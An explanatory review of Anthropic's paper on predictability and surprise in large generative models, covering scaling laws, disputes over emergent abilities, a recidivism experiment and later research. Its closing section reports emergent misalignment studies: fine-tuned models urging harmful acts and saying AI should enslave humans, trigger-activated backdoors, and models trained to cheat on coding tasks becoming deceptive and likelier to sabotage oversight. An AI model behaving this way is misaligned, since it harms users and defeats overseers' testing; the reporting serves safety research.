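# Anthropic's "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" and its policy implications

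## The paper's thesis and what scaling laws predict

A large generative model is a neural network that learns from a vast amount of text, images or other data and can then produce similar material. The best-known early example is GPT-3, a text model OpenAI released in 2020. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, a company that builds such models, argue that the models' overall performance improves predictably as developers scale them up, but that nobody can foresee their specific abilities, the uses people will find for them or what they will write on a given occasion. They think the predictability attracts developers and the unpredictability makes the consequences of releasing a model hard to anticipate.

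*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* has thirty authors. Anthropic posted it on 15 February 2022, and it appeared that June in Seoul at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Jack Clark, Deep Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote the text. Ganguli ran most of the experiments, and Clark drafted the arguments about developers' motives and about policy. They hoped to reach policymakers as well as technologists, funders and academics. Anthropic's web page for the paper links to a separate policy memo. The abstract on that page calls the mixture of predictability and surprise "unusual", while the later conference version uses the stronger word "paradoxical".

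Ganguli and colleagues did not present their individual points as new. Others had already written about scaling laws, open-endedness and the spread of large models, and the team described its own contribution as highlighting "the complete picture together with its implications". Five of the team's thirty members had also co-written the 2020 paper that established scaling laws for language models, so the team was partly drawing policy lessons from its own earlier results.

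### Four features

The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion, written 175B. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A downstream task is a specific job, such as addition or answering exam questions, on which people test the trained model. A metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score, such as the share that are exactly right. Testers often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into the model's input before the real question, without training it any further.

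Ganguli and colleagues attribute four features to large generative models:

- Smooth general capability scaling: the model's average error on a broad body of data falls predictably as size, data and compute grow, and this tends to go with better performance on downstream tasks.
- Abrupt specific capability scaling: performance on one particular task can stay near zero or chance through several sizes of model and then rise sharply, as three-digit addition did in GPT-3. Later writers usually call such an ability "emergent".
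- Open-ended inputs: a model accepts any text on any subject, so its makers may not know about a whole area of competence until somebody happens to ask the right question.
- Open-ended outputs: even for a fixed model, input and topic, the answer varies and is hard to control.

A model's overall performance can change gradually while its performance on a single task changes quickly, because any one task is a tiny part of what the model does. Because models are open-ended, no list of tests can cover everything they might do. This is why the paper discusses red teaming, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful behaviour before others find it.

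Smooth scaling is the only one of the four that helps a forecaster. It is also the best measured.

### How loss falls with scale

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions, so a model with a loss of 2.0 typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%, while one with a loss of 1.9 gave it about 15%.

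Experiments in machine learning are usually noisy, and in some areas a change of random seed is enough to change the result. Loss at large scale turned out to be much better behaved. As Ganguli and colleagues tell the history, Joel Hestness and colleagues noticed in 2017 that machine translation and speech recognition improved smoothly with model size, and Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues put the relationship into numbers in 2019. Then Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted the loss of language models over several orders of magnitude. For model size their formula is

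L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N_c a constant that they fitted to the data. A formula of this shape is a power law, and on a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line. To find what doubling the model does, divide L(2N) by L(N). The constant cancels, which leaves 2^−0.076, or about 0.949. So each doubling takes about 5% off the loss, whatever size the developer starts from. A tenfold increase takes off about 16%. Halving the loss would need a model some 9,000 times as large, which gives an idea of how dearly a developer pays for this kind of reliability.

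The formula holds only while data and training time are plentiful. A huge model trained on a small dataset soon learns all it can from it, and a small model cannot store all there is to learn from a huge dataset. Either will do badly if training stops early. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which the scarcest one limits the yield.

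Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made the same point with a single formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which came out in March 2022, a month after the Anthropic paper:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here D is the number of tokens in the training data. Scaling cannot bring the loss below 1.69, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, the term for size is 0.06 and the term for data is 0.25. Doubling the parameters on the same text would lower the loss by only about 0.013, while doubling the text would lower it by about 0.044, so GPT-3 had too little data for its size.

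Most later models were also trained on too little text for their size, because their developers had followed Kaplan's proportions. On Kaplan's figures, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five and a half times larger and the training text less than twice as long. Hoffmann's group found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's own Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the text, using roughly the same compute.

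This casts doubt on the Anthropic paper's statement that scaling laws accurately predict the correct proportions, but it does less damage to the paper's main idea. The loss of models built to the 2020 recipe did fall along the predicted line, even though a better recipe was available. A scaling law extrapolates from one way of building models, and a good fit is not evidence against another way that needs less compute.

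### A forecast about film ratings

A company deciding whether to pay for a bigger model cares about lower loss only if it makes the model more useful. Ganguli and colleagues ran a small experiment to connect loss to usefulness. They used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of a million ratings in which about 6,000 people score some 4,000 films from 1 to 5, and held back 10,000 ratings as a test. For each test rating, they wrote a sentence giving the person's age, gender and occupation, up to 500 films the person had already rated, with their scores, and the film whose score the language model had to predict. They calculated the model's prediction by averaging the five possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

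The metric was root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A perfect predictor would score 0.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The error in recommending films fell smoothly as model size increased. The largest model did better than a simple average, although nobody had designed or trained the models for this task and they had about a hundredth of the data that the best specialised system uses.

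"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" then extended the trend and estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system. The largest model in the paper's experiments had 52 billion, so the extrapolation covers about fourteen more doublings, each reducing the error by a little under 0.01. The training data would have to grow along with the model, so the cost would rise much faster than the size. The paper concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models as recommendation systems in this way for several years, and that it might not be worth the money even then.

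A steeper line would have supported spending the money. If each doubling had cut the error by 0.06, parity would have come at around 208 billion parameters, a size that several companies had already reached by early 2022. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a model with extra training on the rating task might have produced such a result. In either case, the forecaster can estimate roughly what a level of performance will cost, but not which films the system will get wrong.

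The estimate of 800 trillion parameters extends a trend line over a factor of 15,000 in model size, which is too far to trust. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" describes the number as hard to believe and notes that better algorithms could shift the curve. But the estimate could be a hundred times too high and still have been a good reason not to start the project in 2022.

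### The strong claim and the weak one

"Smooth general capability scaling" combines a strong claim, that loss falls predictably with scale, with a weak one, that models with lower loss are on average more useful. The paper's wording of the weak claim is inconsistent. In the introduction, loss correlates "loosely" with performance on many tasks, but a few pages later it correlates "well". Ganguli and colleagues also warn that neither claim implies smooth progress on any particular task. Their film experiment supports the weak claim, but it covers only one task, on which the score happened to change smoothly.

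OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) soon provided a clean test of the strong claim. Researchers fitted a power law with a floor to a series of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made their prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using its partial results. GPT-4's final loss, measured on internal company code kept out of the training data, was very close to the prediction. This is far better evidence than a curve fitted to finished models, because the forecast could have turned out wrong.

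Recent work still draws this distinction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts language-model scaling among the most robust empirical laws in machine learning, but adds that it improves downstream performance only "to a lesser extent" than loss. Two models trained with the same compute can score very differently because of post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. The study therefore looked at the best models rather than the average. Using data from about 7,000 models, it estimated, for each of six tests, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute do not exceed. At 10^24 operations, this score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

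They then fitted the curve to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so a developer who planned from the old curve would have underestimated the score that a given amount of compute could achieve. Knowing the compute helped only moderately. The curve missed its target coverage by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Among models without post-training, some scored lower than others trained with less compute.

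This is decent support for the weak claim, but it leaves a large gap. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the relationship lasts as methods change, comparing older and newer models only within the range of compute that both groups covered. They didn't test whether the relationship extends to models bigger than any yet built, which was the question that mattered to the developers Ganguli's group had in mind.

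### Capability indices

By 2026, much of the discussion of predictable progress concerned indices that merge many tests into one number, rather than loss or single tests. The best-known public one, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Google DeepMind has its own index. In October 2026 the company reported that this index had risen at a steady rate, with its new model Gemini 4 Argon above the trend, according to the news site Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports, as a first finding, no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

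A steady line of this kind shows change over time, so it is not a scaling law, although it looks like one. A scaling law describes the effect of varying scale while the method stays the same. Between releases, a company may buy more chips, find a better algorithm, clean its data or change its post-training, and the index reflects the combined effect. The index can therefore bend upwards when spending on compute speeds up, or flatten when chips run out, without any change in the scaling law. For example, Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and more organisational investment. Extra compute moves a model along a scaling curve, but it appears as a departure from the trend when scores are plotted against time.

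Changes in method also affect the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures around 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The gain may not extend beyond fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The evaluation group METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary of its report in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in late November that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the recent Gemini models, according to Faisal (2026),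 *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. None of this is evidence for or against the power law for loss.

An index also averages away differences that a user would notice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's scale, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the order reversed on software engineering alone, with Fable at 167 and Astra at 164. A buyer choosing a model for programming by overall score would have picked the weaker one.

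## Sudden gains on single tasks: the evidence and the dispute

An average can rise steadily even when one of its parts changes suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples, all from the existing literature.

| Task | Model family | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | OpenAI's GPT-3 | under 1% below 6B parameters | 8% at 13B, 80% at 175B |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | DeepMind's Gopher | under 30% below 6B | 60% at 280B |
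| Writing programs | Google's program synthesis models | 6% at 68B | 13% at 138B |

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

Addition is the most striking of the three examples, but OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13B and 175B parameters, a thirteenfold difference in size, so performance could have improved suddenly or fairly evenly across that range. The programming example is weaker. The score roughly doubled when the model doubled in size, which looks abrupt mainly because the score had hardly changed over the previous hundredfold increase.

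Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen. To explain how the jumps can coexist with smooth scaling overall, they compared them to daily weather, which is harder to predict than seasonal averages because single data points vary more than broad averages do. The comparison is right about averaging. If a thousand abilities each appear suddenly but at different model sizes, their average rises steadily. But weather fluctuations are temporary, whereas once a model family can add at one size, it can usually still add at the next. The team worried that a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly, and that tests on smaller models would not reveal it in advance.

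### Emergent abilities

Four months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the phenomenon its standard name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defining an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, and cited the Anthropic paper for the point that performance on some tasks is unpredictable.

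A strong example is Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175B parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google then scaled up its PaLM model from 62B to 540B parameters without those changes, and the score jumped well above chance. Extrapolating from GPT-3's flat results would have missed this gain, and the developers' suspected explanation was also wrong.

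The size at which an ability appears varies between models. GPT-3 began to do arithmetic at 13B parameters, but Google's LaMDA needed 68B. On MMLU, Chinchilla rose well above chance at 70B, while Gopher needed 280B for a comparable jump. Wei and colleagues expected better data and training to lower such thresholds further, so a regulator could not rely on a fixed size to tell when a given ability becomes possible.

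Some scientists object to the word "emergent" itself. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, point out that in physics it refers to a system whose parts organise so that a much shorter description predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows without tracking the molecules. Emergence in this sense need not be abrupt, and a jump in a test score is no evidence of it unless researchers also find new structure inside the model. Their objection to the word is reasonable, but forecasters still need to know whether the jumps are real and whether anyone can predict them.

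### The dispute over metrics

Wei and colleagues had already noted that the scoring rule might cause some of the jumps. If a long answer earns a point only when every character is right, the score doesn't show steady improvement until that improvement is nearly complete. They checked six tasks with sudden gains from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were near chance. But this didn't let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

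In 2022, AI safety researchers argued online about what smooth loss curves meant for tasks on which performance jumps suddenly. One thought the curves gave a more accurate picture than the Anthropic paper did, and predicted that small models' results alone would be enough to work out how large models would score. A critic replied that people were choosing the smooth curves after the fact. The critic said nobody had shown that loss curves differed between tasks about to jump and tasks that would stay flat, and that if they all looked alike, forecasters could not use them to tell which ability was coming next. The critic added that abrupt changes inside a network sometimes leave almost no trace in its overall loss. The first researcher agreed that it would take an experiment to move from "we may be able to predict" to "we can predict". The smooth curves were therefore evidence about the cause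 of the jumps, but not yet a method of forecasting them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion about metrics into a general explanation. They quoted Ganguli's group as one source of the claim that abilities emerge "quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". Their argument starts from the power law for loss. If a model's loss per token falls smoothly with size, the probability p that it gets any one token right rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). Now suppose that an answer has k symbols and scores a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent,

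probability of an exact answer ≈ p^k

expected number of wrong symbols ≈ k(1 − p)

Raising p to a power bends a gentle curve into a steep one, while the number of wrong symbols changes in proportion to p. For three-digit answers, the following values of p reproduce GPT-3's scores:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Exact answers | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8% | 2.4 |
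| 0.43 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 0.93 | 80% | 0.2 |

These values are illustrative and were chosen to fit the scores, not measured. They also rely on the assumption that digits are independent, which is false for addition because a mistaken carry makes the next digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this, but find that the approximation still gives curves of the right shape.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains could come from the scoring method, using four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on longer answers stayed low until the models were large, then jumped. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the same answers were scored by how many edits it would take to correct them.

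Small tests also exaggerate jumps. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions. When the team generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. But four models are very few for judging a curve, especially since the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest.

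In their broader survey of BIG-Bench, two scoring rules, exact matching and all-or-nothing multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these rules, because if most do, most jumps will occur under them whatever the cause. A more direct test gives the objection stronger support. When the team rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately produced an apparent emergent ability in a small network that reconstructs images by scoring it with a rule that had a sharp cut-off.

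### Replies to the objection

Exact matching is often the right metric. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. A bank has no use for a total with most of its digits correct, and a program that fails on one line may not run. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told the magazine that Schaeffer's group had not explained how to predict which metrics would jump or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable. Both replies accept the mathematics, but together they leave much of Ganguli's group's message to policymakers intact. A smooth curve under a partial-credit metric is useful only to people who measured it beforehand and know how it translates into success on the task.

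Du, Zeng and colleagues found discontinuities that partial credit does not remove. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared the models' scores with their loss rather than their size. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

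The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer. They also responded to the Brier score result. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and above the threshold their models did no better than that. The score fell only because the models became less confident in bad guesses. A metric can therefore improve smoothly without any improvement in the ability.

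This is good evidence against the strongest version of the objection, though narrower than it looks. The four tests cover only two kinds of task, school and professional exams and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese, and the researchers tried the continuous metrics only on the exams. The value 2.2 also depends on their training text and how they split it into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a warning threshold. The result supports the claim that a flat stretch in scores can end without warning, but not the claim that an ability arrives all at once, because scores climbed gradually past the threshold.

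Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suspected that part of the disagreement came from chance. Developers usually train one model at each size, because large models cost too much to train repeatedly. Zhao's team trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and those that had not. With the same data and training settings, some seeds produced a smooth curve across sizes and others a sudden jump.

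As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trained one model per size would see roughly this jump. Models needed at least three layers, or at least two "attention heads" per layer, to succeed at all (an attention head is a component that looks up earlier parts of the text). Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

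Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its top layers 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed even to produce an answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into one group with accuracy near zero and another at or above 25%. Above 20%, all of them succeeded. The two groups remained distinct when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times the size succeeded reliably with the 10% mixture.

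Both sides may be right, because an individual model can either have an ability or lack it while the probability of having it rises smoothly with scale. Estimating that probability would require training many copies of a model, and no developer will train a frontier model 80 times. It is also uncertain how widely the finding applies, since the language-model experiment restarted only part of the network and mostly tested whether the model could follow a format.

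### Can anyone forecast a task score?

Scores on multiple-choice tests should be easy to predict, because each question has few possible answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to score in five model families to find where predictability disappears. They started with the probability a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write, divided it by the total probability of the listed answers, and marked the model right if the correct answer was the most probable of them.

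Most of the predictability is lost at the division. On a set of difficult science questions, about 90% of the questions showed a strong correlation between training compute and the first probability. Only 40% did after the division, and marking answers right or wrong reduced the correlation further. For example, if a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but that of a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%, it now gets the question wrong even though it has become better at predicting the right answer. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of wrong answers will change, which ordinary scaling laws do not cover. The Brier score did not solve the problem because it also depends on the wrong answers. This limits the remedy in the 2023 paper, which Schaeffer also led, because a continuous metric may smooth out a jump and still be hard to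 predict.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On some of the other 28, larger models did worse or performance rose and fell, while on others the results were too noisy to use or showed no trend. Only one category, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, resembles the sudden gains described in *Predictability and Surprise*. An S-shaped curve fits these tasks best, and a forecaster who has seen only its flat beginning cannot tell where it will turn upwards.

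The other categories still support the broader claim that specific abilities can't be predicted from a scaling law, but they don't show that abilities appear abruptly. Some of the irregularity also comes from the experiments. A test of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that used different model designs and a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

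More careful experiments may remove some of this disorder. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even models with 4 million parameters follow a scaling law for loss if researchers thoroughly tune training settings such as the learning rate. They could not find a reliable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but the law was visible though imprecise with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model can make a regular trend look irregular. However, this work improves forecasts of loss, not of abilities. For abilities, the researchers rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data reach the same abilities at the same loss, and they acknowledge that those abilities are often hard to know in advance.

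The most successful forecast of an ability so far predicts when it will appear within a single training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny language models and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came before. Earlier research had found that a component that attends to the previous token forms before this ability does. The component's appearance gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on loss. Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to new models. The predicted interval contained the moment the ability appeared in all 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

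Howe also built a case designed to make the rule fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful in itself, the component formed in ten models that could not learn to copy, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Combining the component with an early behavioural sign of copying eliminated the false alarms. This is real forecasting, because the rule was fixed before the results came in, and it does better than the sceptics of 2022 might have expected. But it works only if someone knows which ability to look for and which internal component forms before it, so it could not warn of a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. It also does not predict how large a model must be to learn the ability at all.

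### Fast progress is not the same as a jump with scale

Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A graph of these scores over time looks much like the graph of GPT-3 learning to add.

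The March and November scores are a different kind of evidence, though. The GPT-3 models shared a method and differed mainly in size. The March and November models came from successive generations, so their scores, like the capability indices, can mix the effects of scale and better methods. Two scores eight months apart also can't show whether the rise was sudden or steady. To find abrupt scaling in the sense used in "Predictability and Surprise", a developer would have to train models of many sizes with the same method and run the test on each. Someone deciding in March what to prepare for by November would have been about as surprised whatever the cause.

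## Uses and outputs that nobody tested in advance

A model's ability can improve gradually with size and still surprise its developer if nobody has asked the model to use it. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to open-endedness, their second source of unpredictability. Open-endedness doesn't depend on abrupt jumps in ability, so it would remain even if every jump turned out to result from how ability was measured. The developer of an ordinary program can list its functions because somebody wrote each of them, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

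Customers can fine-tune a model after its release, training it further on a small set of examples, which makes advance testing harder. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3, found inputs that made it discuss any subject, so a product built for one purpose gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

### Predicting who will reoffend

For their main experiment, Ganguli's team chose the task of predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. People were not using language models for this, and the team thought they never should. Some American courts score this risk with a proprietary system called COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, including their COMPAS scores and whether they reoffended. ProPublica found the scores inaccurate and racially biased, although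 race is not among the 137 facts that COMPAS considers. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with little or no experience of criminal justice to make the same prediction from short descriptions of the defendants. Their errors and bias were similar to those of COMPAS.

Ganguli's team gave language models the same descriptions, which listed each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A second version of the prompt added the defendant's race. Each prompt began with 50 other cases and their correct answers, less than 1% of the data. The team then compared the probabilities the models assigned to "Yes" and "No".

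| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio of false positive rates, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52B model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52B model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

A false positive here is a person who is predicted to reoffend but does not. A ratio of 1 means that both groups have the same false positive rate, so a ratio of 2.21 means that the rate is more than twice as high for Black defendants. Accuracy rose with model size, and the ratio rose smoothly starting at about 12B parameters.

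Even when the description included race, the largest model wrongly flagged a smaller share of both Black and white defendants than COMPAS did. Its false positive rates were about 30% for Black defendants and 13% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. The model's rates imply a Black-to-white ratio nearer 2.4, which does not match the paper's reported 2.21. Since the model was also slightly less accurate overall, it must have missed more of the people who did reoffend.

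The team noted that the models showed no clear trend with size on another measure of fairness, which compares accuracy between the two groups, and that no single algorithm can satisfy every such measure at once. They also cautioned that the arrest data contain errors and biases of their own, so the figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a real court. The team could not say exactly where the models' bias came from, but thought it was probably a mixture of the 50 examples and the text the models had learned from earlier.

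The recidivism experiment shows how easily a general model can be put to a use its developer never planned. With a paragraph of text and 50 examples, the researchers produced a risk scorer nearly as accurate as a commercial one. The experiment is weaker as evidence of surprise, because they chose a task already notorious for the racial bias they found. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also calls the case "abrupt emergence", which contradicts its own description of a smooth rise. The harm was unforeseen in the sense that nobody had tried this use, but a developer who had tried it on several smaller models could have seen the trend.

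### Toxic replies and invented facts

A model can give different answers to the same question. To measure how toxic (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) these answers can be, Anthropic took 1,000 snippets of text from the internet, half toxic and half not. Models of several sizes each wrote 25 replies to every snippet, and an automated detector scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. After adjusting for whether the snippet was toxic, Anthropic found that toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with model size. DeepMind had reported a very similar trend in its Gopher models.

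So a model can get better at predicting text while its replies get worse for readers. It is unclear how much worse, because the team didn't know whether readers would notice a difference of this size, and people judge the same text differently. Automated detectors can also be biased against some minority groups. The adjustment for the snippets also leaves open whether larger models had become ruder in general or only better at continuing rude text.

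The team's other example of an unpredictable output came from a single conversation with a 52-billion-parameter assistant. They asked it to say something offensive, and it instead listed offences by other AI systems and got the facts wrong. When the person talking to it doubted its answers, it defended them and questioned that person's authority.

Some harms rise abruptly as models get larger. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine (*The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, 2023) that larger models abruptly became more biased on BBQ, a test of social bias, but that the bias fell when researchers simply typed an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

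Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied this remedy in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to steer a model. They found that these models could avoid harmful outputs when told to, starting at 22B parameters, and typically got better at it with more size and more of this training. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that models below that threshold can do it too. Neither paper repeats the 2022 toxicity experiment, so they don't show that the trend of toxicity rising with model size has reversed. But the 2023 results are a reason not to assume that trend holds for models with different training, since larger models were typically better at avoiding harmful outputs when told to.

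### Abilities found in finished models

The best historical support for the paper's claim is a 2022 finding from a group at Google Brain, reported by Quanta Magazine. The group showed that a model could solve a mathematical word problem when the prompt made it explain its reasoning, while the same model failed on the problem otherwise. Anyone who had tested the model only with plain questions would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. A low score therefore measures how a model performs with one way of prompting, and a developer can't rule out that somebody may later find a better one.

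Matuschak, in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, notes that this technique was discovered long after OpenAI had developed GPT-3. He also quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei recalled that OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. He worried that a company might unknowingly build a model that was very good at cyberattacks. Amodei helped write the 2022 paper, so his account doesn't independently confirm it, but he was describing events inside the company that built the model.

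Ganguli put the difficulty to Quanta Magazine in a few words: to study such abilities, "you have to have a case in mind".

### Bad code, bad character

Fine-tuning has since produced a stranger result than any in the 2022 paper. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that wasn't labelled as insecure. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the researchers, who were interested in how well models can describe themselves, then had the model rate itself. It gave itself 15 out of 100 for the security of its code and 40 for its alignment with human values.

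That made them suspicious. They asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. But when they asked about harmless subjects, such as what to do when bored, it recommended taking expired medication and wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called the discovery "totally accidental". A tester working through a list of dangerous requests might well have passed this model.

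According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the team asked AI safety researchers before publication to rate how surprising various possible results would be, because people often call a result predictable once they know it. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. In another experiment, the team trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know it would have missed the bad behavior.

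In "emergent misalignment", "emergent" refers to bad behaviour spreading beyond the training task, whatever the model's size. Size may still matter, since the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code.

Within months, OpenAI researchers reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They did so by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and also by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong advice. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and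 weakening it reduced the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on about 200 examples of good behaviour undid the effect of the insecure code.

Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on flawed data does not always make a model broadly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only when fine-tuning had left the model slightly incoherent or when the model was slightly misaligned to begin with.

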